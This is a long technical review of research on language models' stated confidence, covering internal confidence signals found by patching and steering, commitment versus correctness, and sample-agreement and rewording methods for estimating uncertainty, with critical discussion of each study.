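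Judging whether an answer is correct is harder than judging whether a question is difficult. A model can recognise a difficult question from its subject or the obscure names in it. To recognise that its own answer is wrong, it needs information it didn't use when answering, such as the result of rechecking a calculation or a recalled fact that conflicts with the answer. Reasoning helps, possibly because it gives the model a chance to find such a conflict before it states its confidence.

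Kim and Kang's results fit this distinction. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 for separating the models' own right answers from their wrong ones across different questions. When the comparison was between a right answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question, confidence was higher for the right one only 55% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second comes from harder questions and from answers supplied to the models. Still, a large part of the 0.70 probably reflects differences between questions.

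Boubnovski Martell and colleagues measured difficulty separately. One model listed possible answers to each question, and another checked whether the right one was on the list. The resulting score, called coverage, doesn't use the tested model's answer or reasoning. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence. Stated confidence added information beyond coverage and the reasoning-based score in only 6 of 18 settings. This was a demanding test because computing coverage requires the right answer, which a user normally doesn't have.

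Models don't always identify difficult questions either. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and to rate their confidence, the difficulty of each question and whether its outcome could be predicted at all. None of these ratings tracked the models' accuracy well. Human experts' ratings did, so the questions differed in difficulty in ways that the models' ratings missed.

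An experimenter can control for difficulty by comparing confidence only between right and wrong answers to the same question. In the earlier river example, stated confidence averaged 90 when the model answered "Danube" and 70 when it answered "Dnieper". Difficulty can't explain the 20-point gap, because both answers are to the same prompt, but a preference for the more familiar name could. Asking which river is shorter would test that, since "Dnieper" would then be the right answer.

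The distinction could also explain the results on edited prompts. Replacing "longer" with "lengthier" may make a model name the wrong river without making the question look harder. If stated confidence mainly tracks difficulty, it will stay the same while accuracy falls, as it did when Llama 3 8B classified movie reviews with the direct method. An edit that makes the question look harder without changing the answer, such as adding an obscure technical term, should lower confidence while accuracy stays the same.

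## What a stated confidence reflects inside the model

If a model still states high confidence after an edit makes its answer wrong, it may have misjudged the answer or never assessed it. Its replies look the same in both cases, but researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can look for the signal that produces the stated confidence and change that signal directly.

### Changing activations instead of words

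Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token, and the numbers in it are called activations. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks transform each token's activations separately.

Researchers choose a layer and a token position and intervene there:

- **Patching** replaces the activations with those from another run.
- **Ablation** of activations, unlike ablation of words, leaves the text intact. It usually replaces the activations with an average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to this one.
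- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations. For confidence, the direction is usually the average activations in high-confidence runs minus the average in low-confidence runs. Adding it should raise stated confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

Deleting "longer" from the river question can change the activations at every later token, whereas a patch replaces the activations at one position and keeps the prompt's words the same. Suppose a researcher supplies the answer "Danube", and the model's stated confidence averages 88 when the question uses "longer" and 40 when it uses "shorter". The researcher then reruns the "shorter" prompt, but replaces the activations at the line break after "Danube" with those from the "longer" run. If confidence rises to 76, the patch has restored (76 − 40)/(88 − 40), or 75%, of the difference. The activations at that line break can therefore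 carry most of the word's effect on confidence.

Researchers also train probes, simple models like SAPLMA and P(IK) that predict a property from the language model's activations. A probe can show that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the language model uses it.

Patching one position at a time can miss effects that depend on two positions together, much as leave-one-out scores miss redundant words. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching one position with patching two at once in 185 runs on three models. In 171 of them, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when both positions were patched. Finding no effect from patching a single position is therefore weak evidence that the position doesn't matter.

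### A signal that forms just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues asked when a model works out its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and a request, ending in a colon, for a confidence phrase. The model might assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the result later, or it might assess the answer only at the final colon, after reading the request. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

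| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest in layers 21–25 | Strongest in layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Partly restores confidence, most at layer 25 | Almost fully restores it, after layer 30 |
| Ablation | Partly disrupts confidence, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupts it, after layer 30 |

The same interventions had no effect at the token right after the line break. For the patching test, the researchers replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages, which made the model state the lowest level of confidence. They then restored the original activations at one position. The nearly full recovery at the colon is unsurprising because the model's output comes directly from there. The earlier recovery at the line break is better evidence of a stored signal.

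Kumaran and colleagues moved the line break's activations between questions to test whether they only held a copy of the answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence stated on a high-confidence question, and activations from a high-confidence question raised the confidence stated on a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused much smaller shifts.

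They also blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as in a control. This supports the stored-signal account, although most digits stayed the same under either block. With the longer prompt, the block had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the signal also travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between. The researchers call retrieval from the line break the dominant pathway, though not the only one. The blocking results alone seem too weak to show that it is dominant.

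The stored signal contains more than token probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The 38% figure is uncertain, because the activations explained about 75% in another analysis in the paper. Steering at the colon before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The results are consistent with that, but the extra information could also concern how difficult the question is or how familiar the answer is.

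Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for signs of evaluation in the same model's behaviour by asking it whether each of its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions was correct. It approved 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.48, about chance, for token probability.

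These figures concern the model's verdict rather than the truth, so they would also fit a signal of how firmly the model stands by its answer. Two other results support evaluation more directly. The probe weakly predicted which wrong answers the model would correct on a second try (AUROC 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the behavioural measures). The model also rejected wrong answers from elsewhere more reliably than its own errors. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong, it scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the supplied wrong answers were plausible and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. But a model's own errors are harder for it to detect because they come from gaps in its knowledge.

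### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence when its answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the right answer in its place. For both prompts, they subtracted the average logit of six low ratings (0 to 30) from that of six high ones (70 to 99), then traced which components caused this gap to differ between the prompts.

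The effect was concentrated in a small part of each network, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74–79% of the gap.

The researchers then tested whether these components respond to an answer's truth. In one example, they asked the model for Henry Feilden's occupation, and it answered "architect". The table shows how much the gap changed on average for Qwen when they substituted other answers, and how many of the ten most important components stayed the same.

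| Substituted answer | Example | Change in gap | Shared components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 of 10 |
| Alias of the right answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 of 10 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 of 10 |

Replacing the model's answer lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Neither exact spelling nor length explains the drop. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true.

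The researchers' choice of questions limits this conclusion. They kept only cases where substituting the right answer sharply lowered confidence, excluding those where it raised confidence. In a model that could detect correct answers, the substitution would usually raise confidence. When the researchers searched the excluded cases separately, the top ten components had none in common with the first set. The overconfidence circuit may well be insensitive to correctness while other parts of the model respond to it.

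Steering the ten components cut Llama's ECE on one question set from 0.570 to 0.020. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting ECE suggests that the model was wrong more often than right, so lowering all its stated confidences would also have reduced the error. Rescaling the stated confidences with a standard formula, without changing the model's internals, cut the ECE to 0.008.

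### Commitment compared with correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested whether stated confidence is a better predictor of what a model will do than of whether it is right. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice during the first stage.

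The study used four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four reasoning models (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode). The questions came from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but only the reasoning models answered the last two sets. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probability in the models without reasoning, the difference was only 0.015.

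A gap of 0.16 alone doesn't show that confidence measures commitment, because a calibrated estimate of correctness can produce a similar gap. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5. Confidence then perfectly predicts whether the model abstains, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.83, the same as for the simulated difficulty score in an earlier section. The gap is 0.17.

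The paper addresses this problem by subtracting the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The paper argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither. That holds only if the noise doesn't also affect the decision. If a model overrates an answer, and so both states high confidence and commits to the answer, the remainder will predict the decision but not correctness. The result is therefore consistent with a separate commitment signal, but also with a mistaken evaluation that affects both stated confidence and the decision.

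Probes on Gemma 4 gave similar results. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the decision depends on the model's internal state, whereas correctness may depend on facts it never learned. Steering gave causal evidence that both stated confidence and token probability can influence the decision. The researcher took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and steered along the rest. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained.

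A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested abstention on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA. Kumaran and colleagues first had four models choose among four answers, then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers.

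Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. But the researchers built the steering direction from the difference between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. Steering along that direction should change abstention, so the experiment provides little evidence about *stated* confidence.

The companion study also found information about confidence at the colon before the answer, where activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence. In the trivia experiments, the signal at that colon was weak and steering there had no effect. The question format may explain the difference. A model can assess listed options before choosing one, but with an open question it has no answer to assess until it has written one.

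### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy even though its activations contain information about both. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04, so the directions were nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information for calibrated confidence but doesn't use it when stating a number.

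Almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a low similarity is expected by default. Two probes can also use different directions and still make similar predictions if the features they rely on tend to occur together. The better evidence for unused information is that Mistral 7B's ECE on maths problems fell from 0.351 to 0.033 when Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each stated number.

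The wording of the request also affected how the directions for high confidence and high accuracy lined up. They were weakly aligned when the prompt asked only for confidence, with a similarity of up to 0.26, but opposed when it asked for both a rating and a solution, reaching −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", though the prompt they print asks for the rating first, and they measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the request itself or from the model preparing to solve the problem.

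Two related papers also found information inside models that is missing from their stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe had better calibration and ranking than the stated confidence of two reasoning models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes detected intermediate-step errors that stated confidence missed, and describes stated confidence as a check on whether the output looks plausible.

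A probe trained on correctness may instead track whichever answer the model has settled on. This seemed to happen in *Not One Belief*, which trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and kept it fixed as the conversation continued. When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer.

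### What the two accounts predict for edited prompts

A model's stated confidence may reflect its evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, or how ready it is to keep that answer. These explanations overlap because a model that wrongly judges "Dnieper" to be correct will also be ready to keep it. Either can therefore explain why confidence stays high when "lengthier" leads to a wrong answer. They differ more clearly when the experimenter chooses the answer.

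| Change, with the answer fixed as "Danube" | If confidence reports evaluation | If it reports commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "longer" becomes "shorter" | Large fall | Little change |
| A sentence before the question warns that mistakes are costly | No change | Fall |

The first row matters only for questions the model can answer. Most questions in Kim and Kang's supplied-answer tests were too hard for the models, so the models' weak preference for right answers over plausible wrong ones is inconclusive.

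None of these studies combined a one-word edit to the question with measurements inside the model. A better experiment would use questions that a model answers correctly in nearly every run, whether the question says "longer" or "shorter". The experimenter would supply each river as the answer to each version, with and without the warning, and record the model's stated confidence and its decision to commit. Patching the line break between versions would show whether the word and the warning act through the same stored signal.

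The position of an edit matters on either account. If the confidence request comes after the answer, changing its wording can't alter the signal at the line break, only how the model turns that signal into a number. That step seems sensitive to wording. Zhao and colleagues repeated their truth substitution with four versions of the confidence request. The gap fell by an average of 10.63 with "How certain are you that it is correct?" and 3.35 with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?", although six to eight of the original ten components remained important after rewording. In the river prompt, the confidence request comes before the answer, so an edit to it could affect the answer, the stored signal and the final number.

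Whether a model commits to an answer also depends on wording. In the companion study, an instruction to abstain below a given level of confidence worked for GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that worked best. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%.

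### How far the results carry to other models

The finding about commitment has the broadest support because testing it requires only the models' replies. In 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

The internal results come from open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. The signal after the answer also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but ablating the line break in Magistral had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained other copies of the signal. The four papers on stored confidence and commitment share a lead author at Google DeepMind, so independent replication would be valuable.

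Specific components and probes transfer less well between models. Zhao and colleagues found that mostly MLP blocks mattered in Qwen, but that two attention heads were important in Llama. The probe in *Not One Belief* behaved similarly in Llama 3 8B after the answers were cleaned up, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models. For closed models such as GPT-5.6, outside researchers can test how confidence and commitment respond to prompt edits, but they can't patch the activations to find out why.

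## Using agreement across samples and rewordings as confidence

An experimenter can infer a model's confidence from how much its answers vary across repeated runs and rewordings of a prompt, instead of asking the model to state it. Confidence counts as high if the answer stays the same throughout and low if the answers scatter. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works on closed models. Its main weakness is that a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

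### From a set of answers to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several prompts with the same meaning.
2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt.
3. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Danube" and "It's the Danube" count as the same answer.
4. Calculate a score from the sizes of the groups.

The simplest score is agreement, the share of answers in the largest group. The other common score, semantic entropy, uses the share $p_g$ of answers in every group $g$:

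$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. When there are more than two distinct answers, entropy can differ even if agreement is the same. Splits of 60–40 and 60–10–10–10–10 both have an agreement of 0.60, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) favors agreement because it takes less computation.

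In the river example, the model answered "Danube" in 43 of 50 runs with "longer" and 34 of 50 with "lengthier". Pooling both wordings gives 77 of 100, so agreement is 0.77. The entropy is 0.54, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two rivers. The model's average stated confidence in the same runs was about 88. An agreement of 0.77 does not mean "Danube" has a 77% chance of being right.

Small samples make agreement look higher than it is. A model that guesses at random between the two rivers will average 0.69 agreement over five runs, because one river has to come up at least three times.

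### Errors that depend on one wording

Repeating a single prompt measures agreement only for that wording, so an error caused by the wording can recur in nearly every run. Suppose the correct answer is "Danube". One wording leads the model to answer "Dnieper" 95% of the time and "Danube" the other 5%, while each of four other wordings leads it to answer "Danube" 90% of the time. An experimenter who repeats only the first wording finds an agreement of 0.95 on the wrong answer. Sampling all five equally gives "Danube" a share of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, so the majority answer is correct and the lower agreement indicates some doubt.

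*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui et al., 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B was given the equation √(x + 2) = 2 and had to pick the value of (x + 2)². The model chose a wrong option for the original problem but the right one for all seven rewordings. The original answer came from a run at temperature 0, so repeating that prompt would probably have produced the same error.

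### Sampling across rewordings

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tested an early version of the method in *Just rephrase it!* They used greedy decoding, so the variation in answers came from the wording. A second copy of the model wrote ten new versions of each multiple-choice science question, following one of four rules: replace words with synonyms, change the sentence structure, rewrite the question more freely, or expand it with detail. The table shows the synonym results for Mistral 7B on two question sets. For the original questions, the researchers assumed 100% confidence in every answer.

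| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, original | 74.2% | 0.258 | 0.50 | 0.517 |
| ARC-Challenge, ten rewordings | 61.9% | 0.120 | 0.85 | 0.512 |
| ARC-Easy, original | 86.6% | 0.134 | 0.50 | 0.269 |
| ARC-Easy, ten rewordings | 75.3% | 0.045 | 0.93 | 0.297 |

(This version of the Brier score adds up the errors for all the answer options, so it runs higher than the one in the first section.)

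The gains in AUROC overstate the method's benefit. A constant confidence of 100% always has an AUROC of 0.5, and the rewordings lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points. If a bad rewording makes a question unclear, the answers vary and the most common one is often wrong, so the method can raise AUROC by introducing errors that are easy to detect. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and confidence, barely improved on one set and got worse on the other. Token probabilities from the original questions had slightly better Brier scores on both sets (0.503 and 0.264), without the extra runs.

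*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests what rewording adds more fairly, by keeping the total number of answers fixed and varying how many wordings they come from. In its method, semantic-invariant perturbation sampling, a model answers several paraphrases of a question, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The method measures uncertainty by the total variance of the answers' embeddings, rather than by sorting the answers into groups. The table shows how well this measure predicted GPT-3.5's errors on 1,000 questions from each of two sets.

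| Wordings × answers to each | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Asking six wordings once each worked slightly better than asking one wording twelve times, with half as many queries. The paper describes these results as better calibration, but AUROC measures how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so the results don't show whether the scores match accuracy. Cox and colleagues also report that paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, but their comparison prompt was also a randomly chosen paraphrase, so any harm from paraphrasing would have affected both conditions.

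They also measure how much a model depends on the exact tokens of a question. Their prompt sensitivity ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}$$

where $U_t$ is the total variance of the answers, $U_e$ is the part that comes from differences between wordings, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the river question, the wording part is 0.0081 and the total is 0.1771, so the ratio is about 0.05. Chance differences between samples also contribute. With $n_s$ answers to each wording, the paper expects a ratio of about $1/n_s$ from a model that ignores wording, or 0.02 for 50 runs.

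With two wordings and six answers to each, this baseline is 0.17. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 0.34 for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 0.38 for the chat version. Cox and colleagues conclude that training a base model into a chat model makes it more dependent on exact wording. That would conflict with Qin and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models were usually less sensitive.

The ratio is weak evidence for this conclusion because unanimous answers inflate it. If all twelve answers to a question agree, both variances are zero and the formula gives 0.5, even though the wording had no effect. If half of the questions had unanimous answers and wording made no difference to the rest, the average ratio would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17, or about 0.33, almost the same as the base model's result. A chat model that gave unanimous answers more often would have an even higher ratio. The AUROC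 results support the conclusion better. Spreading twelve answers over six wordings raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions, while the base model gained less than 0.01 on both.

Averaging over rewordings can also make other confidence scores more stable. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this averaging to produce a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. For the river question, a confident model would return only "Danube" and an unsure one both rivers. The sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on raw token probabilities. Most of this reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, while the paraphrases mainly helped keep the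 sets stable when the wording changed.

### Repeating one prompt

Repeating one prompt is simpler and still detects many errors. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) define answer instability as the entropy of the final answers to one prompt. They sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and took the majority answer.

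| Five answers | Cases | Wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Any disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error. But 40 of the 101 errors occurred despite full agreement, so a user who checked only the unstable answers would have missed about two in five.

The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.66 for exam questions, 0.68 for maths problems, and 0.96 for instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure is a special case because the researchers recorded each of those replies only as meeting the instruction or not, so the score used the same check that decided correctness. They also found that instability performed about as well as semantic entropy, but the two calculations were nearly identical because both grouped answers by exact match.

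*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a small test posted on the forum LessWrong, also found that more stable answers tended to be more accurate. Its author, an engineer, asked four models for the total playing time in one season of eight sports leagues, repeating each question five times in separate conversations. Across 64 averages, the stability of the answers explained 94% of the variation in accuracy, while stated confidence explained 2%. The 94% is partly a result of arithmetic, because when most answers are right, a single bad one lowers both the average accuracy and the stability. Some outliers were stable but wrong because a model had repeatedly guessed too many games. The author describes the work as generating hypotheses, and it can't do much more with only one type of question.

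### Agreement, token probability and self-ratings

The early comparisons between agreement and stated confidence gave mixed results, partly because they used different questions and prompts. Bao and colleagues compare more measures, but they test how well these predict a problem's difficulty, not whether the model's own answer is right. They define difficulty as the share of other models that fail the problem. The table shows the average rank correlation with difficulty (1 would be a perfect match) on two sets of maths problems.

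| Measure | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across seven rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Semantic entropy of seven answers to the original | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Self-rated difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.390 | 0.466 |
| Stated confidence as a number (reversed) | 0.293 | 0.386 |
| Stated confidence as a phrase (reversed) | 0.338 | 0.291 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 |

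Disagreement across rewordings predicted difficulty slightly better than disagreement across repeated runs, and both predicted it better than the self-ratings or the token measure. Solution length did about as well as disagreement did and takes only one run. The ranking was similar when Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had solved.

The table isn't a strict ranking, because different measures cover different sets of models. The token measure averages over the whole reply, including the reasoning, so we can infer little from its low score about the probability of the answer itself. A measure can also predict how difficult a question is without distinguishing right from wrong answers to that question, which was also a problem with stated confidence.

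*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared how well three measures predicted whether GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was correct on 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, and 11 of the 50 questions had no readable stated confidence, so the test doesn't establish which measure is best.

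### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model has learned a false length for the Dnieper and answers "Dnieper" in all 100 runs, whether the question says "longer" or "lengthier". Agreement is 1 and the entropy is 0, the same as for a model that always gets the question right. More runs or more synonyms can't reveal the error, because they don't change the length the model learned.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a similar case in programming. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looked different but behaved identically, and all three left the final element out of a count. Grouping programs by behavior is normally the right approach, but here it put all three in one group, showing full agreement on a wrong result.

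Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the samples varied in meaning. This follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors have full agreement and some right answers don't. But other methods also did poorly on these errors, including P(True), which had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. As models grew from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer, but self-consistent errors did not.

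Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around these misconceptions.

Ding's main experiment shows how often high agreement can mislead. It used 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. On the graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its answers were more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's but no more accurate. These models are now old, and the questions were hard for them, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to current models.

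Some of this agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that Ding's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered. Repeating the same prompt can't detect this kind of error, but varying the order of the options can.

Reasoning can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, it rose from 38% to 51% on a set of maths problems. The result held when only problems that the model got wrong in both modes were compared. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, so agreement among reasoning models isn't necessarily a worse guide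 overall, but disagreement is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

A second model can catch some self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But comparing models can't catch errors they share, and Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict.

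### Cost, long answers and faulty rewordings

Stated confidence can come with the answer in a single call, while measuring agreement takes at least five or six. Rewording the prompt adds more calls. Bao and colleagues' method uses seven to write the new versions, seven to check that they mean the same thing, and seven to answer them. A set of reusable instructions avoids the first two steps but tests only the wording of the instructions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Brier score was best at about five rewordings, because accuracy kept falling slightly as they added more. Five or six answers can show that a response is unstable, but they can't estimate agreement precisely. Even with ten answers, if the true share is 0.77, the estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

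Short answers such as "Danube" and "Dnieper" are easy to group, but long answers are hard. The usual test, which *The Confidence Manifold* and Tan and colleagues both use, counts two answers as equivalent if an entailment model classifies each as implying the other. "The Danube, which flows into the Black Sea" and "The Danube, which rises in Germany" name the same river, but neither implies the other, so a strict test would separate them. Bao and colleagues instead ask a model whether two answers mean the same *as answers to the problem*, which avoids this but relies on another model to compare them correctly. Cox and colleagues use embeddings, which avoids fixed groups, but opposite answers can have similar embeddings.

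A rewording that changes the question can lower agreement even when the model is sure of its answer to the original. One of Yang and colleagues' questions asked which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, with saliva in the mouth as an option. The expanded version added "through enzyme secretion", which hints at two other options, "Enzymes in the stomach" and "Enzymes in the small intestine".

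Changes of format can also lower measured agreement by making some answers unreadable. In one example from Bao and colleagues, seven rewordings produced three answers of A, two of E and two replies with no readable answer. Bao and colleagues count every pair that includes an unreadable reply as a disagreement, so only 4 of 21 pairs (19%) agree. Among the five readable answers, 4 of 10 pairs (40%) agree.

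### Training a model to state the result

If a model could learn to state how much its answers would agree across repeated samples, users would get that information from a single reply. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B and registered the plan, including the test of success, before the results came in.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to give its most common answer with a confidence based on how many of the ten were correct. The target confidence ranged from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper presents this as teaching the model its own consistency, but the target measured correctness rather than agreement. Ten identical wrong answers would agree completely but get a target of 5%. The training therefore used the answer key to label errors that agreement misses.

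The registered version kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of stating low confidence. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not part of the registered plan.

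| Version | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Registered version | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| All questions | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| All questions, targets shuffled | 0.501 | not reported |

The failure with shuffled targets shows that the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format. The new confidence also ranked answers better than the entropy of the model's first token, which scored 0.701.

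The trained model stated either 5% or 95% confidence for 992 of the 1,000 questions. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. The model's heavy use of these two values probably reflects the training data, since it had got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of the questions. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both versions, so training on false answers can't be the main reason for the drop.

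Cacioli estimates that the trained model kept about three-quarters of the information in ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. The 0.999 comes from counting correct samples, which a user without the answer key can't do. The improvement carried over only partly to MMLU's exam questions, which were not in the training data. AUROC there rose from 0.535 to 0.616. The experiment used one small model and one training run, and Cacioli treats the second version as exploratory until someone repeats it.
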